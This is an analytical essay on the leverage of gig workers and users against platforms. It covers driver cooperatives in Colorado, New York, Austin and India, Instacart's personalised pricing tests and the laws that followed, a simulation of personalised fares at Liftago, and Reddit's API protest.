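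That number is small. Even if all 95 or so logged-in drivers were free and inside Denver's city limits, the nearest would be about 0.6 miles from a rider on average. The service area also includes Boulder, Fort Collins and Colorado Springs. If the same drivers were spread across ten times the area, the average distance would be about two miles.

An airport run from the city centre nets the driver about $35, according to Hoodline's *Fed-Up Denver Drivers Launch Rebel Ride App To Take On Uber* (2026). If every one of the 2,000 rides paid that much, the 1,200 drivers would average $58 a month, so nearly all of them must earn their living elsewhere. Passengers do pay less. According to Hoodline, a scheduled airport trip costs about $54 on the cooperative and $67 on Lyft.

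The cooperative's income is tight as well. If its average fare is $30, its 20 per cent share brings in $12,000 a month for insurance, licensing, software and staff. Colorado used to charge every ride-hailing company $111,250 a year for a permit, which would have taken more than three-quarters of that income, or $4.64 a ride. After the cooperative lobbied, the legislature cut the fee for small companies to $16,000, or 67 cents a ride, High Country News reported.

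Uber can also afford to lose money on some trips. An Uber executive told Colorado legislators in March 2026 that the company lost money on about a quarter of its rides in the state, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). On a short trip, Uber might charge the passenger $8 and pay the driver $9. A cooperative that charged the same fare and promised drivers 80 per cent of it would pay $6.40. Its drivers would therefore earn less than Uber's on the trips that Uber subsidises, and the cooperative would have few profitable trips to subsidise the others.

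### Austin without Uber and Lyft

After Uber and Lyft left Austin in May 2016, local technology entrepreneurs set up RideAustin, a non-profit that opened within weeks. It relied on donations, and drivers kept the fare apart from small fees. This made it a friendlier place to work, but drivers had no formal voice because they neither owned it nor voted on its rules.

RideAustin's published records cover nearly 1.5 million trips between June 2016 and April 2017, or about 4,800 a day. That is more than ten times the New York cooperative's daily total in its best year, in a much smaller city. RideAustin also competed with other new apps in Austin during that time.

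Uber and Lyft returned at the end of May 2017, and RideAustin lost more than half its rides within weeks, though neither its app nor its drivers' terms had become worse. Passengers went back to companies they knew, which could also afford discounts, and with fewer passengers, RideAustin's drivers had less reason to keep its app open. It survived as a much smaller service until it closed in 2020, during the pandemic.

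RideAustin had both software and start-up money and still could not keep its passengers, which is good evidence that lacking them is not the whole problem. It is less useful as a model, because cities rarely lose Uber and Lyft at once, and companies that leave can return whenever the rules suit them.

### Bharat Taxi and the gap between drivers and rides

India is trying a state-backed cooperative, Bharat Taxi. Eight national institutions founded it, including the dairy cooperative Amul, the fertiliser cooperative IFFCO and the state's rural development bank, according to Prokerala's *Bharat Taxi signs up nearly 8 lakh drivers, 41 lakh customers*. It charges no commission, treats drivers as member-owners and aims to cover the whole country by 2029.

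In August 2026 the government told parliament that Bharat Taxi had registered 848,000 drivers and 4.4 million customers and was providing 11,106 rides a day (IANS, *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026)). That is one ride a day for every 76 drivers. If a busy driver does ten trips a day, there is enough work for about 1,100 people. Drivers had earned 837 million rupees since the launch, a little under 1,000 rupees per registered driver, which is roughly what a driver might hope to make in a day.

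Half of Bharat Taxi's rides, 5,574 a day, were in the Delhi region, where tens of millions of people live. Mumbai had 197 a day. RideAustin carried nearly as many passengers a day in Austin, a city of about a million, as Bharat Taxi does in Delhi. Bharat Taxi is young and may grow quickly, but so far it has many members and very little work for them.

A platform that takes no commission also needs someone else to pay for its software, support and marketing. Public institutions can cover those costs for longer than crowdfunding could in New York. But whoever pays may also make the decisions, and ministers are closely involved in Bharat Taxi. Indian Cooperative's *Bhajanlal Launches Bharat Taxi; Mohol Eyes Expansion to 500 Cities* (2026) reported that a state chief minister and a national minister launched the service in Jaipur. If the government objected to a fare that drivers had voted for,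 it is unclear whose decision would stand.

### Namma Yatri, a low-fee company

Namma Yatri, which isn't a cooperative, has had more effect on the Indian market. The payments company Juspay launched it in Bengaluru in late 2022 with the city's auto-rickshaw drivers' union. The app later became a separate company with investors that include Google. Anyone can inspect its code, but drivers have no vote.

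In 2023 it began charging drivers a flat fee instead of a commission, either 25 rupees a day or 3.50 rupees a ride. The daily fee is cheaper for drivers who complete at least eight rides a day. A driver who collects 1,200 rupees in a day would pay 300 at a 25 per cent commission, but 25 on the daily fee. Under a flat fee, the platform also cannot earn more by taking a larger share of the most expensive trips, as the British audit found Uber doing.

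Larger companies followed. Rapido and Ola moved auto-rickshaw drivers from commissions to subscriptions, and Uber did the same in February 2025. This is the clearest case of a small rival changing the incumbents' terms, though competition may not have been the only cause. Indian tax authorities had treated subscription platforms differently from those that take a commission, which gave the companies another reason to switch. Nothing binds the companies to the new terms, and they can raise a daily fee as easily as a commission.

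Drivers who work all day gain a good deal from a flat fee, but a driver who makes only one 80-rupee trip in the evening would pay 31 per cent of that fare for a day's access.

### Who decides how dispatch works?

Members of a cooperative can vote for a fairer dispatch rule, such as sending each trip to the driver who has waited longest, and someone then has to write it into the software. New York's drivers could elect a board, but when they and the engineers split, the engineers kept control of the code and the drivers then worked through a contractor's system.

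The Colorado cooperative can adapt TADA's app and runs everything except the app's development. Its members can therefore set prices and the grounds for removing a driver, but they would probably need TADA's help to change how the app matches cars with passengers. TADA has less reason than Uber to resist such changes, since it doesn't profit from underpaying Colorado's drivers. But the cooperative has only 2,000 rides a month, so it may wait a long time for a custom feature.

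CoopCycle, a federation that began in France, comes closer to joint control. It develops delivery software for local courier cooperatives and licenses it for commercial use only to organisations that workers control. By the early 2020s it had around 70 member groups, mostly small and mostly in Europe, which decide together what to build. If 70 groups split a bill like New York's $50,000 a month equally, each would pay about $714. Sharing software across cities spreads its cost but doesn't increase the density of couriers and orders within each city. Many members work for local shops and businesses that book deliveries in advance, so having a courier nearby matters less than it does for hot meals.

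Giving every recruit a vote can leave the people who do the work with little say. If all 12,000 of New York's recruits had been voting members, the 100 or so who worked for the cooperative would have held less than 1 per cent of the votes. The Massachusetts drivers' union avoids this by requiring drivers to have completed 100 trips before they can vote on a contract. Such a rule protects people who depend on the work, but a new cooperative with few trips would have hardly any voters.

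New York's bylaws also gave two board seats to staff and a consultative role to passengers. The cooperative held monthly assemblies at first and set up a panel to review deactivations, which was more than Uber's drivers had. By 2024 the elected board was largely inactive, and a former manager, the treasurer and the dispatchers made the daily decisions. Several drivers told Tortorici that power should rest mainly with drivers. In Colorado, where the organisers had studied New York's mistakes, every board member at launch was a driver.

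Drivers must buy a $300 share to become owners of Drivers Coop-Colorado. This probably discourages many, since they may get only one or two trips a month, but it also gives those with a vote something to lose. The membership agreement requires the cooperative to tell owners about meetings and how they can take part.

The agreement also makes members independent contractors with no right to workers' compensation if they are hurt. Employee protections still cost money when drivers own the platform, and drivers who vote for sick pay must fund it from their own fares. A cooperative may have good reasons to delay these protections while it is small, but its members carry the same risks on its trips as they do on Uber's.

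A vote on prices also has limits when members use several apps. Colorado's cooperative charges a flat rate with no surge pricing. On a Saturday night, Uber might pay a driver $30 for a trip that pays $20 through the cooperative. A member who has both apps open and takes the $30 trip leaves a cooperative passenger waiting, even if she voted for the flat rate.

### Have cooperatives changed Uber's terms?

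A cooperative might help drivers who never join it if Uber had to match its pay. But the cooperative in Colorado provides 2,000 rides a month, so Uber has little reason to notice, and there is no good evidence that Uber has raised pay there in response.

When Uber and Lyft threatened to leave Minneapolis in 2024, the drivers' association announced a plan to bring in the Drivers Cooperative. The association's vice-president said the companies were free to go "because we have choices now" (CBS News' *The Drivers Cooperative may be the solution if Lyft, Uber leave Minneapolis*). The companies largely got their way and stayed, although Tortorici writes that they left the city. In June, after the legislature had acted, drivers there began using the cooperative's app to recruit. A replacement that is weeks or months from carrying passengers gives a city council little protection against such a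 threat.

Cooperatives have had more success influencing legislators than competing with rivals. Colorado's cheaper permit is binding and open to other small companies. In New York, the cooperative helped draft a state bill to support drivers who switch to electric cars. Legislators introduced the bill in 2024 but did not pass it.

The Colorado cooperative's treasurer, Ken O'Donnell, backed a more ambitious bill in 2026. It would have stopped ride-hailing companies from keeping more than 20 per cent of what passengers pay, excluding tips and charges such as tolls, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1273 Fiscal Note* (2026). Since the limit applied to the passenger's payment and counted fees charged to drivers, Uber could not have avoided it by raising its booking fee. O'Donnell estimated the bill would add $22 million a year to drivers' pay.

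Uber said it would have to double its prices, and the companies said that insurance and other state requirements already cost them more than 20 per cent of each ride. The cooperative pays for its insurance and licence out of its 20 per cent, which makes that claim look doubtful. But it has also depended on grants, so its example doesn't prove that 20 per cent is enough. Its own 60-cent charge could also have put it over the proposed limit if the state didn't treat the charge like a toll. On a $10 fare, the cooperative keeps $2 plus the 60 cents, which is 24.5 per cent of the $10.60 the passenger pays.

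Opponents also cited a study of Seattle, apparently An and colleagues' research on the pay floor for couriers, which offers little evidence about the effects of a cap on the company's share. In May a Senate committee killed the bill six to three.

Small cooperatives are badly outspent in these fights. An Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2026, mainly for changes to car insurance law (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). That is more than six times what the New York cooperative had raised from foundations and crowdfunding by the end of 2022.

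### Public contracts and shared networks

Public contracts can free a cooperative from needing a car near every passenger. If a transit agency books 40 trips for disabled passengers a day ahead, a dispatcher can give five drivers eight trips each and order them so that each trip ends near the start of the next. The passengers care about punctuality, and the cooperative doesn't have to win them from Uber one by one.

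New York's paratransit service subcontracts more than 30,000 rides a day and pays relatively well, so the cooperative made it the first stage of its growth plan. These contracts kept a small group of its drivers in full-time work after the app failed. But the transit authority hired a contractor, which passed trips to the cooperative, and drivers complained of late payments and poor conditions that their board couldn't fix. A direct contract that set drivers' pay and a deadline for the agency to pay its bills would give members more to decide.

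Colorado's cooperative has bid for work from Denver's Regional Transportation District, which runs the area's buses and trains. Hoodline reports that the district and similar agencies have tended to give this work to established companies. A contract for 100 rides a day would more than double the cooperative's rides, so it would matter far more than registering a few hundred more drivers.

Shared networks address the density problem. Namma Yatri uses an open protocol, a common set of technical rules that can let a passenger on one app book a driver registered with another. If ten small platforms each have one free car per square mile, a passenger who can use only one platform is on average half a mile from the nearest car. If all ten share their cars, the average drops to 0.16 miles.

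A large company gains little from joining the network, because its rivals could then use its drivers. Uber would probably take part only if a law required it or if it feared losing drivers to the network. Even if only small platforms joined, someone would have to decide which car gets the trip when several are equally close, and how to divide the fare between the app that found the passenger and the one that supplied the driver. Members of each cooperative could vote on their own commission, but the network would set the dispatch rule for all of them.

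## What leverage do customers and other users have?

Passengers and shoppers deal with much the same software as drivers and couriers, but far less of their money depends on it. Suppose Uber cuts drivers' pay by 5 per cent and raises fares by 5 per cent. A driver who earned $800 a week loses $2,080 a year, while a passenger who spent $40 a week pays $104 more. It might make sense for the driver to give up ten evenings to fight the change, but not for the passenger. A million such passengers would pay an extra $104 million a year, so a company can gain a lot from a change that no single customer has much reason to resist.

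Customers also have less to fear from losing an account. Uber can close a passenger's account, but she can usually book with another company the same evening. The main exceptions are services where people keep something they can't replace, such as years of contacts on a social network or a forum a volunteer has spent years running.

Customers' biggest weakness is that they often don't know there is anything to complain about. An Uber driver knows that her fares vary, even if she can't tell why, but a shopper who sees a dozen eggs at $4.79 has no reason to suspect that somebody else sees them at $3.99.

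### Instacart's price tests

In 2022 Instacart bought Eversight, a company whose software shows shoppers different prices for the same item and measures what they buy. Instacart told retailers that the software could raise their sales by 1 to 3 per cent. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), Instacart also wrote on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment".

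In September 2025, the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative ran five tests of Instacart with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union. Four took place by video call and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. In each test, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from one shop into their baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots without buying anything. The researchers could use 193 of the 437 submissions.

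About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 per cent above the lowest, with gaps of up to 23 per cent. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8 per cent of the volunteers got the lowest total.

Groundwork Collaborative estimates that such differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. That is 7 per cent of a $17,424 annual grocery bill, and 7 per cent is roughly the gap between the most expensive basket and the cheapest. A family would lose that much only if it paid the highest prices every week instead of the lowest.

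The tests may not have raised the average price. At the Seattle shop, 62 per cent of volunteers saw a box of Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, 22 per cent saw it at $4.69, and the rest saw $4.31 or $3.99, for an average of about $4.73. If the shop's normal price was $4.89, the test made the crackers slightly cheaper on average, and if it was $3.99, the test made them almost a fifth more expensive. The screenshots don't show what shoppers would have paid without the tests.

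The researchers also found no meaningful link between Instacart's prices and volunteers' age, race, gender or income. A sample of 193 spread over five tests could miss a modest difference, but the result fits Instacart's statement that it assigned shoppers to prices at random, without using personal data. The company did say that food brands could use data on shoppers' behaviour to decide who got discounts.

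### Thirteen days to a reversal

The three organisations published their findings on 9 December 2025. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that a senator announced a bill against individualised prices the same day, and that within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. Consumer Reports attached a petition with 41,990 signatures to its *Letter to FTC re Instacart pricing* (2025). On 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. Instacart ended the tests five days later, according to AP's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

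Few of the workers' campaigns in Europe or America have got a company to act so quickly, and the customers needed very little organisation. A few hundred volunteers each spent about an hour, and staff at three organisations did the rest of the work. The evidence was also easy to grasp, since anyone can compare two prices for the same box of crackers.

Instacart gave up little by stopping its price tests. It said only ten retailers had run them. Its customers could also buy the same groceries in a shop. Uber would have to give up much more to go back to published rates for drivers.

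The reversal is also voluntary, so Instacart could start again. It still lets retailers and food brands test promotions on different shoppers. A shop could list the crackers at $4.89 for everyone and give some people a 90-cent discount, so they would again pay $3.99. The volunteers had already found something similar at the Seattle Safeway, where another brand of crackers was $3.99 for everyone but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper.

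### Disclosure and bans

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires most companies that use customers' personal data to set prices to display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". A passenger who reads this beside a $24 fare doesn't learn which data the company used or whether the data raised or lowered the fare. She can compare the fare with Lyft's, but she could do that without the notice.

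In January 2026 the state's attorney general said that Instacart had hidden its disclosures behind fine print and demanded details of its price tests. Instacart replied that it complied fully with the law (Godoy, Reuters, 2026). If Instacart assigned prices at random, the law may not have required it to label the tests.

The FTC proposed a stricter standard in August 2026. If customers reasonably expect everyone to pay the same, a company would have to disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and which types of data it used. The FTC's chairman said the agency had no legal power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, according to FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026).

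One of the FTC's examples, which the law firm Willkie (2026) summarises, is a ride-hailing company that charges more when a user has no rival apps on her phone. People who never compare prices normally benefit from those who do, because a company that charges everyone the same must set its price low enough to keep the customers who compare. A company that could tell the two groups apart could offer low prices to those who might leave and raise them for everyone else.

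Several places have gone further than disclosure:

| Place | What the law does | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Bans grocery prices based on personal data | In force |
| New Jersey | Bans prices based on personal data | Signed in July |
| Seattle | Bans them at grocery chains with 20 or more shops | Takes effect in September 2027 |
| New York City | Bans them in most industries, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Passed by the council in November |
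| New York State | Similar ban | Passed in June, awaiting the governor |

CBS News' *New Maryland law aims to prevent instant grocery price changes in stores* and ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) describe the Maryland and New Jersey laws. Connecticut has a similar ban, and the New York City Council passed its bill by 44 votes to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

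Smalley also notes that public evidence of the practice is limited. New York's council cited a whistleblower who said a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Neither passengers nor a city inspector could easily check such a claim without the company's records. Bans also usually exempt loyalty schemes and ordinary discounts, because customers like them. A grocer could therefore raise its list price and give personal discounts to the shoppers most likely to go elsewhere, though regulators might not accept those as genuine discounts.

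Regulators may soon know more about how companies set prices for customers and pay for gig workers. On 28 October the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart, to explain their methods within 45 days of receiving the order, according to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*. The orders are part of a market study and are not accusations of lawbreaking, according to James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. The FTC began a similar study in 2024, but the Trump administration shelved it.

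### Who gains when prices are personal?

The best evidence on ride-hailing suggests that personalised prices hurt some passengers a lot, help most slightly, and matter less than who sets the price. Most of these laws, however, are based on the assumption that personalised prices hurt customers.

Liftago is a Prague company that matches passengers with licensed taxi drivers by auction. When a passenger requests a trip, nearby drivers send bids, each with a price and a waiting time, and the passenger picks one or declines them all. Liftago takes 10 per cent of the winning bid. Nicholas Buchholz and four other economists analysed 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids from 2016 to 2018. They summarise their *Econometrica* paper in *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published by Microeconomic Insights.

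The same passengers appear many times in the data, so the economists could estimate how much each one disliked paying more and waiting longer. On average, passengers valued their time at about $14 an hour, so they would pay up to $2.33 extra to save ten minutes. The quarter who cared most about waiting and least about price valued their time at about $23 an hour, and the quarter who cared most about price valued theirs at under $5.

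Buchholz and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Liftago set prices itself. In the first simulation, it charges every passenger the same price for a given trip and sets that price and the driver's pay to maximize profit. In another, it also adjusts the price to each passenger's record. Figures in the table are relative to the real auction, which is set at 100. Passengers' surplus is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid.

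| | Drivers' bids | One price set by Liftago | Personal prices set by Liftago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liftago's profit | 100 | 280 | 300 |
| Passengers' surplus | 100 | 67 | 65 |
| Drivers' profit | 100 | 25 | 28 |

Nearly all the harm to passengers and drivers occurs when Liftago takes over the pricing. If it sets a single price, fares rise, drivers receive a smaller share of them, and the share of requests that end in a trip falls from 63 to 47 per cent. Switching to personal prices then reduces passengers' surplus by only another 2 or 3 per cent, and drivers gain because more people travel.

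About 62.5 per cent of passengers are better off with personal prices than with a single price set by Liftago. Passengers as a group can still lose if the others' total losses exceed the majority's total gains. In the simulation, surplus nearly triples for the passengers who care most about price and waiting, and roughly halves for those who care least.

A ban on personalised prices would therefore do little for most passengers if the platform still set every fare. Letting passengers choose between drivers' bids would do far more, because drivers would have to compete for each trip. Uber and Lyft offer a discount to passengers who agree to wait. Charging everyone more for a shorter wait in this way achieved most of the gain from personalising by waiting time, without using anyone's history.

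There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. The economists simulated the alternatives, so no passenger ever faced them. They also assumed that drivers would keep working for Liftago after a 75 per cent drop in profit, because it supplied only a small part of their income. They point out that a larger platform would lose drivers and so gain less. The software would also charge more to a passenger who seems not to care about price, whether that passenger is rich or trying to reach a hospital.

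### Reddit's moderators shut their forums

Shoppers can withhold only their own business, but some users control part of the service. Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, run by unpaid moderators who can close them to the public. The moderators' protest forced out Reddit's chief executive in 2015.

In April 2023 Reddit announced it would start charging for heavy use of its application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to read and post to the site. Its chief executive said AI developers had been training their models on Reddit's comments for free. But independent mobile apps also depended on the API, including Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users by its own count. Many moderators relied on these apps for tools that Reddit's own app lacked.

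At 24 cents per 1,000 requests, an app that made 300 requests a day for each user would owe about $2.16 per user per month, or around $23 million a year for 900,000 users. Apollo and other apps announced that they would close.

Reddit moderators demanded a price that the apps could afford, and continued access for moderation tools and for blind users, who relied on some of the apps. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), a study with an experiment running on Reddit at the time, reports that almost 7,000 subreddits went private on 12 June. The protest briefly crashed the site.

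Reddit did not lower the price, and the apps closed on 1 July. It did exempt some non-commercial apps for disabled users and kept access free for moderation tools. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Reddit replaced moderators of large subreddits who refused to reopen them.

*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) studied 9,125 people who had posted in the forums of six independent apps. It compared their activity in the four months before June with the four months after July. On an average day, 22 per cent fewer of them were active, and they wrote 16 per cent fewer comments. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45 per cent.

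The study's figures do not support its conclusion that 22 per cent of the apps' users left for good. The fall in daily activity also includes people who stayed but posted less often, and some members of any fixed group leave over several months anyway. The clearest sign of a real exodus is that 331 people wrote their last comment on 30 June, compared with about six on a usual day. Another 4 per cent of the group stopped in the following two weeks. Together they make up about 8 per cent of the sample, not counting those who had already quit during the June protest.

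Either way, the departures did Reddit little harm. In the ten subreddits most popular with these users, about 127,000 people were active on an average day both before and after. Reddit lost no advertising income, because the independent apps didn't show its advertisements. Each user who switched to the official app brought in about $12 a year in new income, and Waltenberger and colleagues estimate the total gain at $16 to $18 million a year. In Hirschman's account, customers have power because the firm loses money when they leave, but users of the independent apps had never directly brought in any.

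Reddit's users had contributed posts and moderation, and the moderators' strike showed how much the site needed their moderation. But Reddit controlled the forums and could replace the moderators, which weakened the strike. The moderators had no contract and no procedure that bound the company, so they were in much the same position as a driver facing deactivation, except that they lost no income.

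Volunteer moderators on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, did better the same year. They went on strike when the company stopped them from removing answers written by AI. After talks with their representatives, the company agreed to let them remove such posts. Unlike Reddit's moderators, who were asking the company to give up money, they were asking for permission to do more unpaid work. Reddit has since sold AI companies access to its data for more than $200 million over three years, which it could hardly have done while leaving the API free for everyone.

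### How many people stay away?

Some Reddit users went to Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion sites similar to Reddit. Lemmy's active users rose from 1,385 to about 68,900 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 over the following months before growing again. Even at its peak, Lemmy had fewer than one user for every thousand daily Reddit users.

Something similar happened after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and many users opened accounts on Mastodon, another network of independently run sites. Research that Waltenberger and colleagues review found that people often used both and later returned to Twitter. In one study of people who had moved to Mastodon, only 2.26 per cent deleted their Twitter accounts. That figure is probably a share of those who moved, so the share among all Twitter users would be even smaller. A study of academics attributed their return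 to the lack of a suitable alternative.

People who use two social networks put less pressure on the larger network than drivers who use two apps put on the larger app. A driver who moves ten hours to Lyft gets paid for them whatever her colleagues do, but a person who moves to Mastodon finds only those contacts who have moved too. If she follows 200 people and 20 of them switch, she needs both accounts to keep reading all 200. She therefore keeps her old account, which gives the people who follow her less reason to move.

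If enough users leave a network at once, more may follow, because each departure makes it less useful to those who remain. Snapchat lost three million daily users after an unpopular redesign in 2018. But Reddit's users could stay in the same forums with the same people by taking a few minutes to download a different app, and most of them did.

### Rules that make it easier to leave

Lawmakers have tried to make leaving easier in two ways. Data portability rules let people take their records with them. Interoperability rules require services to work together, so that people who leave can still reach those who stay. Mobile phone customers in many countries have both, since they can switch companies, keep their number and still call everyone they know.

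The GDPR already gives Europeans a right to data portability, which Uber's drivers used. Someone who leaves Facebook can download her photos and posts, but her friends remain there, and a rival has no duty to use the downloaded file. The right helps most when a person's records are valuable by themselves, such as a playlist or a list of past purchases.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied to the largest technology companies since March 2024, goes further. Users can ask for continuous access to their data instead of a single download, and can let another company receive it directly. The act also requires Meta to open its messaging services, WhatsApp and Messenger, to smaller rivals that ask to connect. This duty began with text messages and files between two people, and extends to groups and then calls over several years. It doesn't cover social networks, so users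 who leave Instagram can't rely on it to keep following people there.

The effect so far has been small. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp users in Europe would be able to exchange messages with people on two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiku. Users have to turn the feature on. Signal and Threema, better-known rivals that promise strong privacy, had declined to connect because they thought it would weaken their protections. Anyone who wants to leave WhatsApp for either of them must still persuade their friends to switch too.

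Utah passed a law in 2025 that would extend both ideas to social networks by requiring them to let users move their data and share it with competing services. It was due to take effect in July 2026, so it is too early to know whether people will use it.

Reddit's API had been a voluntary form of interoperability. For more than a decade, people could use the forums without the company's own app and its advertisements. Reddit ended that by setting a price for access, though it never refused access to anyone. A law that required companies to open their services but let them set the price would not have saved the third-party app Apollo.
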